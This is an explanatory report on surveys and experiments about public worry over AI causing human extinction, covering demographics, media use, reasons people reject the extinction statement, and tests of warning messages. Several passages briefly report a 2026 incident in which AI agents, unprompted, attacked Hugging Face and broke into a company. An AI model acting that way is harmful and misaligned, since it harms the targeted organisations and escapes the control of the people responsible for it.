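Women are not clearly more worried than men about extinction. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 17% of women and 16% of men put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. In the Clearer Thinking study, women were more concerned than men about autonomous weapons and inequality, but the difference for superintelligence was too small for the researchers to list. Women may worry more than men about what AI will do to society soon without being more likely to expect it to kill everyone. Asking people directly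 how likely AI is to cause extinction would test this better than asking them to choose three causes.

### People who use AI and people who know about it

In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. General anxiety does not explain this difference, because the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%).

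Age explains some of this gap, because young people were probably more likely to use AI and were also more worried about extinction, though not about nuclear weapons. YouGov did not report a comparison that adjusted for age, but age can hardly explain the whole gap. The youngest and oldest groups differed by 30 points, so age alone could produce the 26-point gap between users and non-users only if nearly all the frequent users were young and nearly all the non-users were old. People who tried AI early may also have been more interested in technology and heard more of the warnings.

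No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this comparison, so it is unclear whether the gap still exists. It may well have shrunk, because frequent users in early 2023 were early adopters, and frequent users now have much more in common with the general public. In the Elon University survey of May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar model in the past week.

The later evidence about knowledge is mixed. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned about extinction at the end of 2024, compared with 36% overall, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Only about one American in eight claimed to know that much, which would be roughly 130 people in a poll of 1,110, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and people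 who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else (43% and 41%). The Clearer Thinking study found no relationship, linear or curved, between knowledge of AI and general concern. But only 10 of its participants called themselves experts, so it is weak evidence about people who know the subject well.

Regular users do think better of AI in other ways. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one, compared with 26% and 47% of the public as a whole. People may start using AI because they like it, or come to like it because it is useful. They can also like AI and still fear it, since a programmer who saves hours a day with an AI system has also seen how much it can do without help.

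Americans overall have not become less concerned about AI as more of them have used it. In Pew's surveys, the share who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while general concern hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, people used AI more than before and thought worse of it. YouGov concluded in December 2025 that greater exposure had not led to greater trust, after 77% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

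AI experts are optimistic about the technology's uses but also concerned about catastrophe. Pew surveys from 2024, summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that 73% of AI experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected an improvement. But more than three quarters of the experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

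The public also expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do. Stanford HAI cites a forecasting study in which the public and experts agreed on only 9% of questions about what AI would be able to do. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Most people's worry about AI therefore cannot depend on expecting superintelligence soon. A person can reasonably fear deepfakes and layoffs while thinking AI will not get much better.

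### Countries

Americans are gloomier about AI than people in most other countries. Stanford HAI relies mainly on a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across these countries, 52% said products using AI made them nervous, and 59% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Both shares had risen since the year before, so some people must have become more hopeful and some more nervous, possibly the same people.

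People in North America and Europe tended to be more nervous and less excited about AI. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in each country were nervous. More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, so doubts in Asia about its impact don't explain the difference. These respondents mostly expected the change to be good, particularly for their jobs. By contrast, 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while most people in India, Mexico and Nigeria expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

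Several things could explain this. People in fast-growing economies have seen new technology arrive together with higher incomes. They also use AI more at work. In a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used it regularly, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Online surveys in poorer countries also reach too many young, urban and educated people, which makes those countries look keener on AI than they are. But the differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

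Optimism can change, however. Nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than anywhere else, while excitement rose by only two.

None of these questions was about extinction, and comparable figures for that are scarce. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Between 9% and 16% chose AI, and between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. The American figure for AI was 16% in August 2025. There appears to be no similar poll for the Asian countries where people are most excited about AI, so we can't say whether people there are also less afraid that it will cause human extinction.

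### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

Polls usually give people a list of answers, which shows what they choose but not why. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The participants, recruited through the website Prolific, briefly explained their answers in their own words. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, weighted to match the US population, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

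Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. One comment could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
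| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was that other problems mattered more. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people thought those dangers were worse. Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war might still support laws to make it safer, so a good part of the disagreement was with the comparison rather than with the claim that AI is dangerous. Younger participants were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), which fits the polls in which young people worry about many kinds of catastrophe at once.

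People who said that AI was not yet a threat often treated this as a complete argument. The argument needs another premise, such as that AI will not become dangerous soon or that society will have time to react when it does. Rodney Brooks explicitly makes the second claim. Some who trusted in human control thought that AI could do only what people programmed or told it to do. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakened the case for this belief, because nobody told the agents to carry it out. The answers all date from 2023, and fewer people might give either reason today.

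Only about ten people dismissed the danger as science fiction, though some who wrote simply that AI would not cause extinction may also have had films in mind. Speakers who soften their warnings for fear of sounding like a film plot may therefore be worrying about an objection that few members of the general public raise. Politicians might react differently because they have reputations to protect.

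Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know why they disagree and may make up a reason when asked. For example, a man who dislikes doomsday talk may write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds more sensible. People may also have several reasons but mention only one, so answering that objection would not change their minds. The participants were also not representative. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, so the percentages are only a rough guide to why Americans in general disagree.

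### Fear of people and fear of machines

Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the extinction statement, because many just repeated that AI was risky. The best evidence of what worries people comes from polls that ask them to compare dangers. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

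Americans gave these answers two months after the news that AI agents had broken into a company by themselves, and in the same month as a widely read warning from an Anthropic researcher. Even then, more of them feared what other people would do with AI than what AI would do by itself. The Clearer Thinking study had found a similar pattern a year earlier, with scams, misinformation and authoritarian control at the top of its list. Most people have met someone dishonest and read about dictators, so they can easily imagine what such people might do with a more powerful tool.

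The 52% who told Quinnipiac that they feared human misuse more did not necessarily dismiss the danger from autonomous AI, since the question made them choose. Many of them must worry about both, because a CBS News poll published the same month found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The third of the public who chose autonomous agents is also a large share for an idea that fewer than one in ten Britons raised in 2024 when asked to name likely causes of extinction without a list.

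## How news, film and social media use relate to worry

Demographics explain little of why some people worry about AI more than others, so researchers have also looked at the news, entertainment and social media people regularly use. Most of the links they found are small, and they point in different directions. In 2023, people who often followed news about AI worried more than others about AI spreading misinformation. In 2020, before ChatGPT, people who followed technology news were slightly more supportive of AI than those who didn't.

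The studies of media use described here are surveys about misinformation in an election, support for developing AI, AI's effect on society or the trustworthiness of AI scientists. None measured belief in existential risk. Surveys are also much weaker evidence of what causes worry than experiments that control what people see.

### AI news and worry about misinformation

In August 2023, 83.4% of 1,000 American adults surveyed were somewhat or very concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), who report the survey in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, also asked how often people saw, heard or read news about AI, with seven possible answers from never to several times an hour.

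With each step up this scale, the odds of being concerned were 1.28 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, a background in science or technology, and knowledge and use of AI tools. The odds are the share of people who are concerned divided by the share who are not. If 80% of a group is concerned, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.28 gives 5.12 to 1, or about 84% concerned.

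About half of the participants got news about AI from television, and their odds of being concerned were 1.47 times those of people who did not. If 80% of people who did not get AI news from television were concerned, the share among those who did would be about 85%. The gap was largest among people aged 65 and over. Yan and colleagues connect this with "mean world syndrome", the tendency of people who watch a lot of television to see the world as more dangerous, but they did not measure how television covered AI.

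The evidence that television differs from other sources is weak. The estimate for print was almost the same, at about 1.43, but was too uncertain to rule out chance. The estimate for television only just passed that test, with a plausible range of 1.03 to 2.11. Yan and colleagues also tested seven news sources at once, so even if none were linked to worry, there would be roughly a 30% chance that at least one would appear to be.

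Some of the link between following the news and worry may exist because news makes people aware of the problem, rather than making those who already knew about it more anxious. People who have never heard that AI can imitate a candidate's voice can't worry about it. The researchers counted the 7.1% who answered "don't know" as unconcerned, along with the 9.5% who said they had no concerns.

Using AI made no clear difference to concern. About a third of the participants had tried a tool such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E, and they were about as likely to be concerned as the rest (an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no difference). A few months earlier, YouGov had found that frequent users were much more worried about extinction than non-users, so results for one worry may not hold for another.

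In July 2025, the University of South Carolina surveyed 1,009 American adults online for its *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), asking how often they read news on websites, social media and other digital platforms. Frequent readers were more likely than others to expect AI to increase misinformation, but no more likely to expect it to replace jobs. They were also more optimistic that it would improve journalism.

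Frequent readers of digital news were not more worried about jobs, which suggests that digital news does not make people afraid of AI in general. They may notice more false stories and fake images because they spend more time where these circulate. Only 26% of the survey's participants were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, about half the share that the Pew Research Center found with a very similar question. The university warns that online panels tend to include too many well-educated people and miss those who are rarely online.

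### When following the news went with liking AI

Surveys from before ChatGPT found weak links in the opposite direction. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, held between December 2019 and March 2020. Participants said how often they came across news about science (never, rarely, sometimes or often) and whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society. Of those who answered either good or bad, 65% said good.

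With each step up in science news use, the odds of a favourable answer were 1.09 times as high. This is equivalent to the difference between 65% and about 67%, which only a very large survey could detect. When Rice and Wu analysed the 20 economies separately, the link was statistically significant only in Australia, South Korea and Sweden. Answers varied much more by where people lived, with 84.5% in India calling AI good for society, compared with 43.4% in France.

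Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had better evidence about change over time because they questioned the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times, they asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, or banning AI, and combined the answers into a five-point scale of support.

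People who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than people who rarely followed it, a modest difference on a five-point scale. This estimate controls for their initial support, age, education, party and other characteristics.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that readers picked up whichever view of AI was more common in the news. Of the 114 newspaper and television stories about AI they examined from between March and early October 2020, 55% presented it as a way of improving life and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. If their explanation is right, following the news should make people less favourable to AI once coverage turns negative. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) note in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that coverage has become increasingly negative.

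News use was linked to support for AI in 2020 and to fear of it by 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI as a whole, while Yan and colleagues measured worry about one misuse. The South Carolina survey found that frequent news readers were more hopeful about one effect of AI and more worried about another, so the change of question could by itself explain the reversal. To find out whether the effect of news has changed, researchers would need to repeat the 2020 questions.

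People can also learn about AI's dangers from the news and still support the technology. In their first survey, Brewer and colleagues asked people what came to mind when they thought of AI. Those who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention AI's benefits, and also more likely to mention dangers such as surveillance, job losses or machines taking over.

### Science fiction

Brewer and colleagues asked people how often they watched science-fiction films and shows, to test part of the claim, often made by critics, that people fear AI because they have watched too many films like *The Terminator*. People who watched more were more likely to mention science fiction when asked about AI, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger to society. Their viewing also did not predict how much they supported AI at the start or how their support changed.

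Very few people thought first of catastrophe. Only 56 of the 1,936 participants (about 3%) mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world, and 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the AI system that attacks humanity in those films. Mentioning a film was not clearly linked to support for AI, but people who mentioned a danger were less supportive. This suggests that people can think of a killer robot when they hear "AI" without expecting it to become real.

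The link between science-fiction viewing and support for AI depended on people's other habits. In the second survey, predicted support on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.77 among science-fiction fans who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, and 2.65 among fans who never did. But among people who regularly followed technology news, fans were more supportive than people who never watched science fiction (2.89 against 2.30).

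These numbers are for people with extreme combinations of habits, so they overstate the effect for most viewers. All the combinations the researchers tested explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences in support. The researchers also did not ask which films people watched, so someone who prefers Data, the friendly android in *Star Trek*, counted the same as someone who prefers HAL 9000, the computer that kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

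A survey like this would also miss an influence that nearly everyone shares. A woman who saw *The Terminator* once in 1984 and has avoided science fiction since would count as a non-viewer, even if she still pictures Skynet whenever she hears about AI. If such stories have shaped how the whole public imagines AI, comparing frequent viewers with non-viewers will show little difference.

### Which outlets people use

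In March 2023, Walter and colleagues asked a panel of American adults about their use of eight kinds of media, including centrist news, Fox News, social media and alternative health outlets. In later surveys, about 1,500 to 1,700 people gave their views of climate science, AI science and science in general by rating 13 statements about each, such as whether its scientists were competent and trustworthy.

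The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings the researchers could explain from political ideology alone, and from ideology and media use together. The last column shows roughly how much media use adds.

| Subject | Year | Ideology alone | Ideology and media use | Added by media use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | 2023 | 31% | 49% | 18 points |
| Science in general | 2024 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
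| Science in general | 2025 | 17% | 38% | 21 points |
| AI science | 2024 | 7% | 17% | 10 points |
| AI science | 2025 | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

The outlets someone used therefore predicted their view of climate science fairly well but their view of AI science poorly. This is probably because American outlets had been taking sides on climate change for decades but had not yet done so on AI. The media data were almost two years old by 2025, but their age probably does not explain why they predicted views of AI science less well than in 2024, because they predicted views of science in general slightly better.

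In 2025, centrist news and social media were the only kinds of media clearly linked with views of AI scientists. People who used more of either thought slightly better of the scientists, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each step up in use. This does not fit the idea that social media makes people hostile to AI, but it provides little evidence about fear, since a person may be alarmed because they consider AI scientists highly competent.

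The questionnaire's closest measure of worry was a statement about unintended consequences. AI scientists scored 2.33 out of 5 on it in 2025, their worst score on any of the 13 statements, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general. Lower scores are more negative. Americans with many different media habits seem to have shared this concern, since the outlets they used predicted so little about their overall view of AI science. That may have changed, because by September 2026 liberals had become much more worried about extinction than conservatives.

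### Why television viewers could be more worried even if television had no effect

A hypothetical town has 500 older and 500 younger people. Of the older people, 80% watch television news and 60% are worried about AI. Of the younger people, 20% watch television news and 40% are worried. Watching the news has no effect on worry, so within each age group viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to be worried.

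| Group | Viewers | Worried viewers | Non-viewers | Worried non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 older people | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 500 younger people | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Whole town | 500 | 280 (56%) | 500 | 220 (44%) |

A pollster who ignored age would find that 56% of viewers and 44% of non-viewers were worried, an odds ratio of 1.62. That is larger than the 1.47 that Yan and colleagues found for television. The whole difference between viewers and non-viewers arises because most viewers are old and older people worry more. Age is a confounder here, meaning that it is related to both television and worry and can create a link between them.

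The numbers above are invented, but the age gap in viewing is real. In the South Carolina survey of July 2025, around 60% of people aged 65 and over preferred television for news, while more than half of those aged 18 to 24 preferred social media. Yan and colleagues adjusted for age, so age alone probably doesn't explain their result. But their analysis left out other factors, such as a general tendency to worry, which might lead someone both to keep the news on all day and to expect the worst from AI.

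Age can also make television look calming. Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to fear extinction from AI. If we swap the two rates of worry in the invented town, 40% of older people and 60% of younger people are worried. Then 44% of viewers and 56% of non-viewers are worried, even though television still has no effect. A study that ignored age could therefore wrongly conclude both that television makes people worry about AI in daily life and that it reassures them about extinction.

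Worry can also lead people to follow the news. A translator who fears for her job may start reading a lot about AI, and a survey would then record her as a worried person who follows a lot of AI news. This reverse causation could account for some of the link that Yan and colleagues found, because they measured news habits and worry at the same time.

A related problem is selective exposure, the tendency to choose media that match one's existing views or interests. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may subscribe to a channel that criticises them, while an enthusiast chooses one that reviews new gadgets. Their views would match their channels even if the channels had not influenced them. Recommendation systems can strengthen this pattern by offering people more of what they have already watched.

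Surveying the same people twice helps with both problems. Brewer and colleagues measured news habits first and then measured how support for AI changed, so the later opinions could not have caused the earlier habits. But people who enjoy technology might follow news about it and grow fonder of AI as it improves, without the news causing the change. About 38% of participants dropped out before the second survey, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

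Researchers can also adjust for too much. In its December 2025 survey, the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found that general attitudes to AI predicted worry about misinformation much better than the amount of news people used. But the analysis adjusted for how uneasy people felt about the growing use of AI. If news makes people uneasy about AI, and this unease makes them expect more misinformation, then comparing equally uneasy people would hide most of the effect of news. So the result does not show that news has no influence.

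Errors in how people report their media habits add to the uncertainty. Most people can't say exactly how often they see news about AI. Random errors would make a real link with worry look weaker than it is. But worried people might also remember more stories about AI than calm people who saw just as many, which would make the link look stronger.

### Podcasts, YouTube and TikTok

Podcasts and social media are the most interesting sources for understanding belief in extinction from AI, but they are among the least studied. Guests such as Roman Yampolskiy can spend hours on podcasts explaining why they expect AI to end humanity, and the most widely read warning of September 2026 spread through social media. In the South Carolina survey of July 2025, 52% of Americans had used YouTube for news in the past week, 28% had used TikTok and 15% had used podcasts or other audio platforms.

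The headline results of the 2026 polls on extinction, such as the 27% of voters who told The Argument it was likely, do not separate people by what they watch or listen to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a Harvard audience about existential risk and compared people by how familiar they already were with it. Familiarity is only a rough substitute for media use, because one person may have learned about the risk from a technical paper and another from a video.

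Even if it asked the right things, an ordinary poll would struggle to answer the question about podcasts because it would include too few regular listeners. The Media Insight Project (2026) found in February that 13% of Americans got news from podcasts at least once a day, compared with 47% for television or streaming. A poll of 1,000 people would include about 130 of these daily podcast listeners. If around 27% of the public thought extinction likely, the listeners would have to differ from everyone else by about eight percentage points for the pollster to be reasonably confident that the gap was not due to chance. In the study by Yan and colleagues, each step in how often people saw AI news was associated with a difference only about half that size.

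The Media Insight Project also counted sports, traffic and weather as news. That makes sense for a general survey of news habits, but in a study of worry about AI it would group people who listen to a football podcast every morning with people who listen to interviews with AI researchers. Age would also distort comparisons between media, because TikTok's users are mostly younger than television's viewers and would probably report more worry about extinction even if the app had no effect on them.

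A better study would record which videos and programmes participants saw, with their permission, and ask them several times how likely they thought extinction was. Researchers could then check whether people became more worried after hearing a warning, or looked for warnings because they were already worried.

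## What experiments show about hearing the warnings

Researchers can find out whether a warning makes people worry by deciding at random who hears it. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 people, half of them old and half young, and shows a video about AI causing human extinction to everyone who gets heads. About 250 old and 250 young people will watch it, and about as many of each won't, so age can't explain a difference in worry between the two groups. Politics, anxiety and anything the researcher forgot to measure can't explain it either, because the coin toss doesn't depend on them. The difference also can't come from worried people seeking out the video, since nobody chose whether to watch it.

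The groups will still differ a little by chance, so researchers calculate a p-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one they found if the video had no effect. They usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Even a clear result applies only to that video, people like the participants, and the moment when they answered.

### The distraction hypothesis

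The largest experiments on warnings about AI tested the distraction hypothesis, a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects other versions of the complaint. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harm they are causing now. He says politicians also use this talk to hide their failure to deal with present problems. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

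The complaint combines a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions. Individuals who hear about extinction might worry less about bias or job losses. Legislators, newspapers and funders might spend their limited time and money on extinction instead of present harms, even if no individual worried less about those harms.

### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individuals on 10,800 people. They ran three experiments through Prolific, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

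One group of participants read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Each participant in the first three groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

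Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed up two questions, because someone can think AI is capable of causing a disaster that will probably never happen. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

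The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions across the three studies, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the likelihood that a few could seem confirmed by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
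| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, as if one person in four had moved up one step and nobody else had changed their answer.

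Ratings of immediate harms rose in six of the seven estimates, though only one rise was clearly larger than chance would produce. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. Perhaps reading about one danger from AI makes the others seem a little more believable.

The exception is the second study, where participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42. The fall narrowly missed the significance threshold after the adjustment, and a critic could reasonably take it as a sign of distraction. But the larger third study asked the same question and found a small rise. Judging from that study's p-values, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely. The headlines could have distracted people slightly, but a large effect would almost certainly have shown up.

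In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring or misinformation, so many participants may have had something milder in mind when they rated existential harms.

### What the headlines could not test

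The experiments are good evidence that people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about what people pay attention to, because the survey named the present harms and asked about them. Someone who had just read five stories about AI killing people might not have thought about biased hiring all week if the survey hadn't mentioned it. Ratings also let people call every problem serious. Asking participants to divide a fixed sum of money between problems would come closer to testing the trade-off that critics fear.

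Newspapers have to choose which stories to run. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty welfare algorithm, readers never learn about the algorithm. An experiment that assigns people headlines to read cannot detect this effect. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions in a single session, so we can learn little from their results about people who hear warnings every week for a year.

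Whether the warnings distract institutions is still an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The paper concludes that the headline experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

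In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an open letter's warning about existential risk. This shows that the subject reached the top of European politics. To show that it distracted officials, AlgorithmWatch would also need evidence that they then did less about discrimination or surveillance than they otherwise would have.

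Causes compete more for money than for concern, because a foundation can't give the same dollar to two of them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to work on present harms, but donors concerned about extinction might equally have spent it on something unrelated to AI. Laws involve less of a trade-off, since requiring tests of AI systems before release could catch both biased and dangerous models.

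In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines take a minute or two to read, so longer exposure to the argument might change minds more. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who argues for stating the fear of extinction bluntly. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

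Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates how far most people moved. Participants chose between seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumps by 20 points when the middle answer moves from one to the other. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

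After the event, participants also reported how familiar they had been with the arguments beforehand. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard of them.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
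| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers raised their estimates of the risk the most, and none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The simplest explanation is that the experts had already heard the warnings. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have better appreciated the objections, but only two of them lowered their estimates, which is too few to need an explanation. The experts in Field's survey also barely changed their views after reading a warning, even though one of the texts was a vivid scenario set in the near future.

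Before Soares spoke, 93% of this self-selected audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on a subject may also be unusually open to persuasion about it.

The study also had no control group, and people sometimes change an answer just because they have had an hour to think about the question. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they disliked the lecture. The organisers could have addressed much of this by assigning seats by lottery and giving both surveys, at the same times, to the people who didn't get one.

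Some participants may also have wanted to please the organisers. They had just listened to a man explain why everyone might die, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The poll was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please, but people can be polite even when nobody will know. The pressure is stronger when a survey asks people directly whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot by the campaigner Noah C. Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of reading. Someone who felt no different might still have said yes out of politeness.

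The lecture may still have had an effect. Newcomers' views shifted more than those of people who knew the subject well, and politeness alone would not obviously explain that difference. But the result is better evidence that a lecture can shift the views of interested newcomers than of how far it would shift the public's.

### Longer texts, videos and other messengers

A newer experiment gave longer texts to people who had not sought out warnings about extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned each person one of five packets of articles. Four explained AI neutrally, either with or without language that made it sound human. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic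 risks and other severe harms. Participants also had to pass a reading test, so the 97 people in the Doomsday group had evidently read the text.

Participants came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. For the second, the data were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. Participants' views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The results were too uncertain to show whether their views had changed on loss of human control, the outcome closest to the argument about extinction.

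Hou and colleagues assigned the Doomsday packet at random but compared the group that received it only with its own earlier answers. The first and second surveys also used different questions about safety testing and loss of control, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set of questions about testing tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The question about AI's effect on society was identical both times, so that result is more trustworthy.

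Readers of the neutral packets reacted in nearly the same way whether the text said that people don't know how AI systems "think" or that they don't know the mechanisms behind them. In a single sitting, the content of the articles seems to have mattered more than language that describes AI in human terms, which critics often blame for exaggerated fears of AI.

Campaigners are now turning to video. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid a popular creator to make received 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. View counts don't measure how many people changed their minds, however, and video is not necessarily more powerful than text. In an experiment on international relations, *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions and found, contrary to its prediction, that the video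 did not provoke the strongest feelings. A familiar presenter talking to loyal viewers might do better, but no published experiment appears to have tested this for AI extinction.

Few experiments have tested messengers either, and some of those used messages in favour of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. People who warn about extinction can't simply copy this method, because scientists do not agree about the risk.

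### Messages that move people to act

Besides changing opinions, campaigners usually want to get people to sign petitions and call their representatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to take such actions. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they chose the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages, so every message was compared with many others.

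Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most population groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

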